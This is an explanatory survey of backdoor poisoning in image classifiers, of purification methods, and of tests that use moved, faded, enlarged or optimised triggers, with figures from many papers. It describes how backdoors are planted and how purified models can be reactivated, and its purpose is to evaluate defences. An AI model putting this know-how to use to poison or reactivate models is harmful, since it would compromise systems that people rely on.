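# Do purified image classifiers still respond to altered backdoor triggers?

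## How image backdoors are planted, removed and declared gone

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the types of road sign. Training on labelled examples adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker hides in what the network learns. When a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives it the label that the attacker chose, called the target label. It classifies all other pictures normally.

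Purification methods change the weights of a backdoored model so that the trigger stops working while accuracy on ordinary pictures stays high. Many bring the response to the trigger close to zero. It is harder to tell whether the backdoor is gone, which depends on how it got into the model and what the method does to remove it.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The simplest attack poisons the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a share of the training images and gives those images the target label. The network then trains on the full set as usual. The poisoned images may show different digits, such as a three, a seven or a nine, and have only the trigger in common, so the network lowers its training error by learning that the trigger predicts the target label.

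*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how well backdoors can work. In one experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, where clean images are always dark. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the backdoored models' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above an ordinary model's, and they failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Another experiment used a road-sign detector and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The model labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. When the team photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

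Users miss the attack because a backdoored model loses little accuracy on clean images. They normally check a supplier's model on held-out pictures, none of which contains the trigger. The risk is practical because many people build on models they did not train. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

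A single formula describes how most triggers enter a picture:

x' = (1 − a)·x + a·t

Here x is the value of a pixel in the original image, t is the value of the trigger pattern at the same place, and x' is the result. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's opacity. It can differ from pixel to pixel, so it also works as a mask that leaves the image unchanged where a is 0. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) write the BadNets patch in this form, with a equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

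If a pixel has brightness 80, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the trigger is white at that point, an opaque patch (a = 1) gives 0 × 80 + 1 × 255 = 255, which erases the original pixel. A faint overlay (a = 0.2) gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 255 = 115, and the picture still shows through. A brighter pixel of 200 would also become 255 under the patch, but 211 under the overlay. A patch therefore puts the same values into every image, while an overlay shifts each pixel by an amount that depends on its original brightness.

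Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the faint overlay in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They blended a cartoon or random noise over whole photographs of faces. With 115 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Later experiments reuse the same few attacks. "BadNets" now usually means a small opaque patch at a fixed position, such as a 3 × 3 white square in a corner, and "Blended" means the faint overlay. SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) computes a different, barely perceptible pattern for each image. Input-Aware also makes a new trigger for each image, but the trigger is visible, resembles a patch, and does not work on other images. WaNet warps the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern, so the stamping formula does not cover it. Label-consistent poisoning alters only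 images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and a search for wrong labels will not reveal the attack. It weakens the images' natural features so that the network relies more on the trigger.

### What purification does to the weights

The defender typically has the model and a small set of clean images, but knows neither the trigger nor the target label. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each purification method clean images amounting to 5% of the original training set. Dunnett and colleagues used as few as two images per class.

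Pruning switches off parts of the network. The idea comes from Gu and colleagues, who found groups of neurons in a late layer of their road-sign model that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Fine-Pruning runs clean images through the model and ranks the filters (the units that detect visual features) in the last convolutional layer by how active they are. It removes the least active ones until accuracy on held-out clean images falls below a limit, then trains the model briefly to recover the lost accuracy. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) instead looks for filters that are sensitive to small weight changes. It searches for the small changes that cause the most errors on clean images, because a backdoored model under those changes tends to misclassify images as the target class. It then learns a score for each filter, aiming to preserve accuracy under those changes, and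 removes the filters with low scores.

Both methods assume that the backdoor is in filters the model doesn't need for its ordinary task, which is only partly true. Wang, Yao and colleagues found in *Neural Cleanse* that the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger were enough to make a backdoor work. But in a traffic-sign model, they had to remove nearly 30% of that layer's neurons to stop the backdoor, because lower-ranked neurons could also carry the signal.

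Fine-tuning keeps the whole network and adjusts its weights by further training on clean images. On its own it often fails, since clean images never show the trigger and give the model little reason to change its response to it. The more elaborate versions force a larger change:

- NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's attention maps, which record where in the picture each layer is most active. If the copy still has the backdoor, this may achieve little.
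- FT-SAM (fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation) repeatedly finds nearby weights at which the model does badly on clean images, and trains it to do well there too. It allows larger shifts for larger weights, which tend to belong to the neurons that react most to the trigger.
- FST (feature shift tuning) gives the final layer, which turns features into labels, new random weights. It then retrains the whole network, with a penalty for returning to the old ones.

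Another family of defenses tries to reconstruct the trigger before removing the backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest mask and pattern that would make the model assign more than 99% of clean images to that class. A backdoor lets a small change move images to the target label, so an unusually small mask marks a class as suspect. In a step called unlearning, the defender then stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes the model on them.

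BTI-DBF, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from the clean images the defender has. It first learns a mask that separates the internal features the classifier needs for correct answers from the rest. It then trains a second network, a generator, to alter images so that the needed features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. Finally, the defender trains the classifier on the altered images, with their true labels, to unlearn the backdoor.

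Reconstruction is approximate, and its quality depends on the attack. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the mask in BTI-DBF's first step, so it can mark every feature as benign. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovers a BadNets patch well, but for Blended it produces a pattern very different from the real one. BTI-DBF failed altogether in *Checkerboard* (2026), where the trigger is a faint pattern across the entire image. The model spread the generated images about evenly over the classes, so they did not indicate a target label.

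Adversarial unlearning has no separate reconstruction step. It alternates between finding image changes that fool the model and training the model to resist them. I-BAU looks for one small change that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the changed images correctly, and repeats. SAU finds a separate change for each image. It favours changes that make the current model and the original backdoored model predict the same wrong class. Such changes are more likely to exploit the backdoor than ordinary adversarial examples, which are small optimised changes that can fool even an unpoisoned model.

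Unlike these methods, which have to work without the trigger, exact purification assumes that the defender has it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) define it in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* as fine-tuning the model on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger, so that the training data directly contradict the backdoor. This is impractical as a defence, but it is a useful ideal to compare the other methods with. Wang and colleagues ran a version of that comparison on six models. The table gives the percentage of images with the original trigger that still received the target label.

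| Model | Before | Clean images only | Reconstructed trigger | Original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90 | 93.37 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Traffic signs | 97.40 | 95.69 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20 | 95.10 | 6.70 | 0.00 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03 | 93.30 | 6.09 | 1.41 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.90 | 10.91 | 3.70 | 0.00 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

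Fine-tuning on clean images alone barely affected the first four models, which had BadNets patches. But it removed most or all of the trigger response in the two models backdoored with the Trojan attack, which shapes the trigger to activate chosen neurons. Fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger worked nearly as well as using the real one on every model. The patches here were small white squares, which are about the easiest triggers to reconstruct, so reconstructed triggers may not work as well against Blended or SSBA.

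### What a low attack success rate can show

The percentages in the table are attack success rates (ASR), the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. For example, if a test set has ten classes of 1,000 images each, the evaluator adds the trigger to the 9,000 images outside the target class. If the model assigns 90 of them to the target class, the ASR is 1%. An unpoisoned model also misclassifies some images as the target class, so the natural comparison is a clean control model's ASR on the same test rather than zero. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly.

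Researchers usually declare a backdoor gone when the attack success rate is low and clean accuracy has hardly fallen. Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 removal methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments, and even by that standard, most methods' results varied widely with the attack, the dataset and the number of clean images. Only FT-SAM and SAU clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, with some loss of clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that clean images from the model's own training data preserved accuracy best but could leave the backdoor in place, for example when plain fine-tuning was used against the Blended attack.

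Outside the laboratory, defenders cannot compute the ASR, because that requires the trigger. They therefore cannot use it to choose a method's settings, and have to trust that what worked on backdoors researchers planted will also work on the one in their model.

The number measured in the laboratory is precise, but it covers very few of the possible triggers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, measures 32 × 32 pixels, so a 3 × 3 patch fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions. With ten levels of opacity, that makes 9,000 possible triggers, before any change in colour, size or shape. The usual test tries one of them on thousands of images.

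Still, people often take a low ASR as support for three different claims: that the model ignores the tested trigger, that it ignores similar triggers, and that it no longer associates the trigger with the label.

ASR is the most direct measure of whether the model ignores this trigger, but it can miss a remaining response. If the attack's target class was a speed limit sign and the purified model classifies triggered stop signs as warning signs, its ASR is zero even though it still responds to the trigger. Recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class, would reveal this. Among the methods that Dunnett and colleagues surveyed, only SAU's developers had reported recovery accuracy, and in the benchmark it was often worse than the ASR would suggest.

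Testing whether the model ignores similar triggers requires a separate measurement. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the Trojan Square model, the success rate of their reconstructed trigger fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender with only the reconstruction would have concluded that the repair had largely succeeded. In another test, they planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, using identical white squares at different positions. A single round of reconstruction and unlearning removed only one of them. This is weaker evidence about altered triggers, since the model had trained on all nine positions, but it shows that a repair can be limited to the trigger it targets. Chen and colleagues had already measured how often a wrong pattern produced the target label, which the two standard measures of purification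 leave out.

Counting output labels cannot establish that a model's weights have lost the association between trigger and target label, because the model may keep most of what it learned and fall just short of giving that label. Min and colleagues doubt that low ASR means removal, partly because purified models relearn the backdoor quickly. But a model that has lost the association can still give the target label for some optimised pattern, since clean classifiers also have adversarial examples. A response to a new pattern is therefore evidence of a leftover backdoor only if a clean control model responds less.

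## Moving, resizing, recolouring and fading the trigger before any purification

Anyone who tests a changed trigger on a purified model needs to know how the model responded to the same change before purification. Before purification, some changes weaken a trigger much more than others. Moving a small patch by a few pixels can stop it from working, while making it brighter or more opaque usually does not weaken it.

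### Moving and recolouring a small patch

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, distinguished a trigger's location from its appearance. Location is the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that contains the trigger. Appearance is the colours and arrangement of the pixels inside that box. They changed one property at a time without changing the model.

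The experiments used two standard image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. A quarter of the training images carried a 3 × 3 patch of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. With the patch in that corner, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. Moving it by 2 or 3 pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, reduced the ASR to below 50%.

For the colour test, Li and colleagues kept the patch in its corner and changed its grey pixels from 128 to other values between 0 and 255. Darker values made the ASR fall sharply, while lighter ones, up to white, had no effect. This suggests the network had learned to respond to pixels about as bright as those in training or brighter, and not to one exact shade. They are cautious about drawing broader conclusions, since a trigger's appearance can change in many ways and they had tried only one.

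Li and colleagues randomly shifted and cropped the clean training images before adding the patch, so it covered the same nine pixels in every poisoned image. This limits how far their location result carries over. Developers usually shift and crop training images at random so that the network does not depend on exact positions, and an attacker who only supplies data does not control whether this happens before or after the poisoning. If it happens after, the patch also moves around during training, and the model should tolerate more movement. Two models with a "BadNets" backdoor may therefore respond differently to the same shift.

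### Flipping or shrinking the whole picture

If a small shift can disable a trigger, a user could shift every picture before classifying it, without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Flip mirrors the picture left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black frame of the original size. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

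| Attack and network | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, VGG-19 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| BadNets, ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Faint patch, VGG-19 | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Faint patch, ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Label-consistent, VGG-19 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| Label-consistent, ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |

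The paper's "blended attack" uses the same small square at 20% opacity, not an overlay on the whole picture. Flipping the picture failed against the label-consistent attack because its symmetrical trigger has the same pattern in the same places when mirrored.

The ShrinkPad figures depend on more than position. A picture shrunk by 2 pixels fits into the frame in 3 × 3 = 9 positions, and one shrunk by 4 pixels fits in 5 × 5 = 25. If all positions are equally likely, the patch stays in its corner 11% of the time after a 2-pixel shrink and 4% after a 4-pixel shrink. For BadNets on VGG-19, the ASR after the 2-pixel shrink is 22.7%, which is above 11%, so the trigger apparently also works in some neighbouring positions. After the 4-pixel shrink, the ASR is 1.6%, which is below 4%, so the shrinking itself seems to weaken the trigger. It blurs the patch and reduces its width from 3 pixels to about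 2.6.

Both methods are nearly free to run, though ShrinkPad costs some accuracy. On the VGG-19 model with the BadNets backdoor, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 91.0% with flipping and to 87.6% with shrinking by 4 pixels. On the same model, Fine-Pruning reached an ASR of 0.7% and Neural Cleanse 0.6%. (For Fine-Pruning, the team left out the usual fine-tuning step, because even one pass through the data could bring the backdoor back.)

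The same network has an ASR of 100% on ordinary pictures and 1.1% on mirrored ones, which is as low as many purification methods get. Flipping a picture does not change the network's weights, so a backdoor can be completely intact even when the ASR for one version of its trigger is low.

Changes that left the trigger in place weakened the backdoor much less. Li and colleagues added random noise to whole pictures until the ResNet-34 model's clean accuracy had dropped to 36.4%, and the BadNets trigger still worked every time. Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also had little effect. The largest drop was in the label-consistent attack's success rate, which fell from 98.7% to 92.6% under the strongest brightness changes. This is consistent with the earlier result about darker pixels, because the brightness multiplier was never below 0.6. A white trigger pixel therefore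 kept a value of at least 153, and the rest of the picture darkened with it.

Position also matters for triggers that cover the whole image. As one such trigger, the team tried a universal adversarial perturbation, a single optimised noise pattern that can make even an unpoisoned model misclassify many images. Its ASR on VGG-19 was 100%, but fell to 3.6% after flipping and 12.4% after shrinking by 4 pixels.

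The team also used saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect the output. With the patch in place, the map of an ordinary BadNets model was concentrated on the patch. After shrinking and padding, it followed the outline of the object in the picture. For 100 test images, the team also compared the channels that contributed most to each prediction. These channels were much the same for a shrunk and padded image with the trigger as for the clean image, but different for an image with the patch in its usual place. This suggests that the models processed the altered picture largely as if the patch were not there, rather than detecting the displaced patch and falling just short of the target label.

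### Making the trigger weaker or stronger

Chen and colleagues had already tested triggers at a different opacity from the one used in training. Their success rate of more than 80% with 115 poisoned images depended on making the trigger more opaque at test time. The training images carried the cartoon at 2% opacity. The model's ASR was 83.00% when the test images carried it at 20%, and 37.26% at 10%. For a noise pattern trained at 20% opacity, also with 115 poisoned images, the ASR was 1.83% at a test opacity of 10%, 53.74% at 20% and 97.43% at 50%. These figures count only predictions with a confidence above 85%, so they understate how often the target label was the top prediction.

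In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) systematically tested triggers at different intensities in training and inference, a method known as TITIM. Intensity means how much the trigger changes the picture. Depending on the attack, it can be the opacity or size of a patch, the strength of an overlay or the amount of warping. For each of seven attacks, on four datasets, they trained one model per intensity and tested every model at every intensity. Shokri Kalisa (2023) had earlier questioned whether the training and inference intensities need to match, in a Delft thesis on federated learning, where many parties train a model together without sharing their data.

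The table shows part of the grid for a square patch on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with 5% of the training images poisoned. The columns are the patch's opacity at test time, and the entries are the ASR in per cent.

| Training opacity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29 | 16.88 | 21.55 | 23.86 | 25.89 |
| 0.3 | 88.95 | 98.72 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.5 | 42.71 | 92.35 | 99.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
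| 0.7 | 10.56 | 20.78 | 98.66 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| 1.0 | 9.90 | 10.25 | 46.49 | 97.01 | 99.98 |

An entry near 10% means no response, probably because the test images include those that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues left these images out, so in their results a figure near 0% means no response.

At a training opacity of 0.2, the patch was too faint for the model to learn reliably. Every other model responded to triggers at least as opaque as the one it was trained on, but not always to fainter ones. The model trained on a fully opaque patch responded 97.01% of the time at opacity 0.7, less than half the time at 0.5, and never at 0.3. By contrast, the model trained at opacity 0.3 gave the target label almost every time at that opacity.

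The same holds for overlays. A model trained with a cartoon blended over the whole image at opacity 0.1 had an ASR of 89.85% when tested at 0.1 and 99.80% at 0.2. A model trained at opacity 0.2 had an ASR of 99.37% at 0.2 but only 21.13% at 0.1. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in an object detector and in text classifiers, where they varied how close the trigger word was to a chosen word.

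The neurons that carry the backdoor partly explain this. The team identified these neurons and recorded their activations on clean and triggered images. The more opaque the trigger in the test image, the further the activations moved from their values on clean images. In a model that had learned a strong trigger, activations on images with a weak trigger were hard to distinguish from those on clean images. This fits the recolouring result of Li and colleagues, in which brighter trigger pixels activated the backdoor and darker ones did not.

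Changing the trigger's size had less regular effects than changing its opacity. The CIFAR-10 results resemble those for opacity. A model trained with a flower 10 pixels wide had an ASR of 98.13% at that width, 34.27% at 6 pixels and 17.09% at 5, while a model trained with the flower at 5 pixels reached 95.82% at 10. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with images 128 pixels wide, larger patches often failed. A model trained with the flower at 8 pixels had an ASR of 99.84% at that width, 37.23% at 12 pixels and 28.82% at 16, the last of which is about the level of no response for that dataset. With a Pokémon character as the patch, the ASR stayed above 98% at every width up to 24 pixels.

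Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of overlap between the small patch and the large one. Enlarging a picture also moves its details, whereas changing its opacity leaves them in place.

ASR also changes irregularly with the strength of WaNet's warping, for a similar reason. The distortion is periodic, so increasing it does not always make it look like a stronger version of the same trigger. On CelebA, a model trained at a strength of 0.4 had an ASR of 95.72% at that strength, 44.39% at 1.0 and 85.42% at 1.6.

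The ASR can also depend heavily on the network. When 10% of the training images were poisoned with a fully opaque patch and the test opacity was 0.3, the ASR was 11.78% for ResNet-18 and 92.59% for SimpleViT, a transformer. Results can also vary for the same network. The paper has two ResNet-18 grids with this patch and poisoning rate, and for a training opacity of 1.0 and a test opacity of 0.5, the ASR is 51.25% in one and 75.82% in the other. The only apparent difference between the grids is the training run.

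### Triggers that vary during training

A backdoor's tolerance depends a great deal on how much the trigger varied while the model was learning it. Li and colleagues showed this by applying their own defence during training. Ordinary poisoning trains the model to give the target label for one fixed version of each triggered image. They replaced this with an average over many versions:

E_θ [ L( f(T_θ(x')), y* ) ]

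Here x' is a triggered image, T_θ is a transformation with random settings θ (a possible flip and a shrink of up to 4 pixels), f is the network and y* is the target label. The loss L measures how far the network's output is from y*, and E_θ is the average over the settings. Training minimizes this average together with the usual loss on clean images. In practice, the team drew one random setting for each image instead of computing the full average.

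The resulting BadNets models had an ASR of 100% on unchanged, flipped and shrunk pictures. For the faint patch, the ASR was at least 98.7%. The label-consistent attack did slightly worse, at 86.0% to 98.7%, and its ASR on unchanged pictures fell by almost ten percentage points on VGG-19. The team thinks this is because the attack had fewer poisoned images, too few to show the model a trigger that keeps changing.

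ShrinkPad leaves black edges. If only the poisoned training images had them, the model might have learned the edges as a second trigger, which could have explained these results. Li and colleagues therefore transformed the clean training images in the same way. The ASR fell steeply when they shrank test images by more than 4 pixels, which was roughly the most shrinking used in training.

Lin and colleagues did something similar with opacity. They replaced half of the poisoned images with versions at opacity 0.1, which is too faint to plant a backdoor by itself. With a single training opacity, the lowest ASR across all test opacities was 10.61%, or practically no response. With a mixture of 0.7 and 0.1, the lowest was 92.77%. With 1.0 and 0.1, it was 66.98%. (The paper's abstract credits the higher figure to the second mixture, but the detailed results do not.)

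When a trigger reaches the model through a camera, distance and angle change its position, size and shape, and light changes its colours. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the trigger on them and photographed them from near and far. In the examples they show, the ordinary BadNets model always gave the true class, while the model with varied triggers always gave the target label. A shorter version of the work, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), concludes that attacks with a fixed trigger are far less effective in the physical world. That is plausible, but neither paper gives success rates for the photographs.

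A backdoor can still work when its trigger is a real object captured by a camera, as it did when Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Road-sign photographs show signs at many distances, so the model had probably learned the yellow square at many sizes.

Chen and colleagues tested physical triggers on 50 photographs, which showed five people from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. The backdoor worked on these photographs only when the training data included real photographs of people wearing the glasses as well as images with digitally added glasses. For each test, the team used only real photographs of the other four people in training. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people. For the other three, the ASR stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses worked less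 well, but with 80 or more poisoned images, they triggered the backdoor from at least one angle for every person.

Lin and colleagues repeated their tests with stickers and sheets of translucent pink plastic and found the same pattern as with digital triggers. Triggers larger or more opaque than in training could work, and weaker ones failed. Success rates were generally lower than for digital triggers.

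### Changing the trigger in training is a different experiment

Some studies vary the trigger's size, position or colour but train a new model for each version. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models this way. They used patches in three sizes, three colours and five positions, and measured how well each model responded to the trigger it had been trained on.

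Patch size mattered a lot. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate on a ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. No position was best on every dataset. Smaller patches did worse in the middle than in the corners on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, patches worked much better in the middle. Colour mattered when the trigger blended into the background. For example, black patches in the corners of handwritten digit images mostly failed because those corners are already black.

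These results show how easily a network learns a given trigger, not how a trained backdoor responds when the trigger changes. A low ASR for a patch in the middle of the picture in this study means the model never learned the backdoor properly, whereas a low ASR after Li and colleagues move a patch means the backdoor works but the model doesn't respond to the patch in its new position.

Abad and colleagues found that larger patches make more reliable backdoors, but a model trained with a larger patch is not necessarily harder to defeat by changing the trigger. The model that Lin and colleagues trained on the 10-pixel flower barely responded to the 5-pixel one, while the model trained on the 5-pixel flower responded to both.

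### Every altered trigger needs a before-and-after pair

Every altered trigger should be tested on the same model before and after purification, and on a clean control model. Suppose someone purifies a BadNets model, moves the trigger by 3 pixels and finds an ASR of 2%. If the shifted trigger had an ASR of only 4% before purification, this result doesn't show that the repair also covers shifted triggers, because there was almost nothing to remove. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read such a test.

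| Trigger (invented ASR, in per cent) | Clean control | Before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Moved by 3 pixels | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Faded to 60% opacity | 1 | 84 | 3 |
| Enlarged from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 | 2 | 98 | 41 |
| Moved to the opposite corner | 1 | 3 | 25 |

Of the shifted and faded triggers, only the faded one is evidence for the repair, because it worked 84% of the time beforehand. The last column alone does not show this difference. The model still clearly responds to the enlarged trigger. One measure of the remaining response is the ratio of the two figures after subtracting the control from each, (41 − 2) / (98 − 2) ≈ 0.41, or about two fifths.

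The same calculation gives (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or a third, for the trigger moved by 3 pixels. That figure is meaningless because it depends on a difference of one percentage point, and the two ResNet-18 models of Lin and colleagues differed by more than 24 points on the same test. Models can differ this much, so a baseline from another paper, or from another model with the same backdoor, cannot replace a measurement on the model being repaired.

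A positive result needs less support than a negative one. In the last row, the purified model gives the target label for 25% of the images, while the clean control does so for 1%. This difference is evidence of a leftover backdoor, regardless of the rate before purification. That rate was 3%, so the model did not respond to this version of the trigger until purification changed its weights.

The experiments on unrepaired models also suggest which changes are worth trying. Shifting a patch by several pixels is a weak test if the patch was always in the same place during training, because the shifted patch probably didn't work even before purification. Strengthening the trigger is a better test. If a model learned an overlay at opacity 0.1, a tester can try 0.2 or 0.3, where the unrepaired models of Lin and colleagues responded almost every time. With a fully opaque patch, a tester may be able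 to make it brighter or slightly larger instead. The clean control matters more in these tests, because a stronger trigger also hides more of the picture and can cause mistakes in a model that has no backdoor.

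## Testing purified models with altered versions of the trigger

The simplest way to test a purified model with altered triggers is to move, resize or fade the original trigger and count how often the model outputs the target label. A positive result would be easy to interpret, because a clean control model rarely outputs the target label in response to a small square that has been moved. Researchers have mostly used optimised changes instead, which produce the target label far more often but can also fool clean models.

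### Plain changes

In their standard set-up, Min and colleagues made the Blended trigger stronger in testing than in training. The trigger was random noise over the whole image, at an opacity of 0.1 in the training images and 0.2 in the test images. Every ASR they report for Blended therefore measures the response to a trigger twice as strong as the one the model learned. The table shows these rates in per cent for CIFAR-10 models with 5% of the training images poisoned.

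| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| Before purification | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.72 |
| Exact purification | 3.37 | 1.12 | 3.21 |
| ANP | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4.56 |
| I-BAU | 5.77 | 3.82 | 5.43 |
| FT-SAM | 2.01 | 4.86 | 7.38 |
| FST | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.80 |

Unrepaired models usually respond at least as well to a stronger overlay as to the original, so this is a reasonable test. All five practical methods did well on it, with a highest rate of 7.38%. I-BAU and FT-SAM stayed a few points above the clean control, but exact purification, which used the real trigger, also did so on two of the three networks. A gap of this size is therefore weak evidence of a leftover backdoor.

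Min and colleagues do not report the attack success rate (ASR) at the training opacity, so readers cannot compare the original and stronger triggers on the same purified model. That comparison would have helped explain their result for BTI-DBF combined with FT-SAM. Each method alone reduced the Blended ASR on ResNet-18 to 2.01% or less, but the combination left it at 42.49%. The combination may have failed to remove the response to the original trigger, or it may have removed that response but not the response to the stronger version. For ANP, the team also tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the best result, but a defender without the trigger could not tell which threshold was best.

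Figures for shifted or resized triggers on purified models are hard to find. It seems unknown whether a BadNets model that no longer responds to its patch after FT-SAM would respond if the patch were moved two pixels to the left or doubled in width. The opacity result doesn't answer this, because even unpurified models respond very differently to a shift than to a change in opacity.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested defended models with trigger variants that were absent from training. The attacker poisons the data with a single trigger, designed on a separate model so that many variants of it produce similar internal features. On an undefended ResNet-18 with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the training trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5%, and the variants averaged 97.1%. Variants drawn at random from the same range, without selection, averaged 75.0%, and variants from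 outside that range averaged 10.1%.

Feng and colleagues then applied several defences. Methods that reshape the model's internal features, including FST, generally reduced the ASR for the variants more than methods that clean up the picture before classification, but often lost more clean accuracy. Repairing a model can therefore weaken its response to variants the defender has never seen. However, the attacker in this experiment designed the trigger to make the backdoor tolerant and chose the variants for their effect on a model's features, so the results don't reliably predict what happens when someone moves an ordinary patch.

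### Small changes optimised for the purified model

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared activations in backdoored and purified models using a score they call the backdoor existence coefficient. They concluded that the backdoor was dormant rather than gone. If so, a slightly different trigger might still activate it, so they looked for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again.

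They planted backdoors with seven attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA, Input-Aware, WaNet, Trojan and LF, which uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training images. They then purified the models with six methods, giving each method 5% of the clean images. For each purified model, they searched for one perturbation, a fixed set of small pixel changes, to add to every triggered image. No pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255. They used 1,000 triggered images for the search and measured the ASR on separate test images.

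For each image, the search tries to make this sum small:

−log p_t − log(1 − p_r)

Here p_t is the probability the model gives to the target label, and p_r is the probability of the most likely other class. The first term falls as p_t rises, and the second falls as p_r falls. Suppose the target label has a probability of 0.3 and two other classes have 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If the other two classes have 0.35 each, it is 1.20 + 0.43 = 1.63. The lower sum is better for the search, since the target label is closer to being the most likely class.

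In the white-box version, the tester has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the sum. The search adjusts the perturbation in small steps and trims the change to any pixel that goes over the limit. In the query-only version, the tester sees only the model's output scores. The search tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the sum, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, over the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

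| Purification method | Original trigger | White-box | Query-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (three attacks) | 1.82 | 94.69 | 42.60 |
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |

With the white-box search, the ASR was at least 85% for 41 of the 42 pairs of an attack and a purification method. The exception was Input-Aware after I-BAU, where the ASR rose from 0.02% to 21.78%.

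The row for Neural Cleanse covers only three attacks because the method left the other four models unchanged. Their ASR was exactly the same before and after, for example 99.76% for Blended, probably because Neural Cleanse did not flag any class as suspect. The paper's own average for the method, an ASR of 57.18% for the original trigger, includes these models. NAD changed its models but did poorly on three attacks, leaving an ASR of 75.47% for LF. It makes sense to set such failures aside, since these models can't reasonably be called purified. The ASR still increases greatly without them. In the 32 of 42 cases where the ASR for the original trigger was below 10%, the average rose from 2.3% with that trigger to 92.1% in the white-box test and 55.5% in the query-only test.

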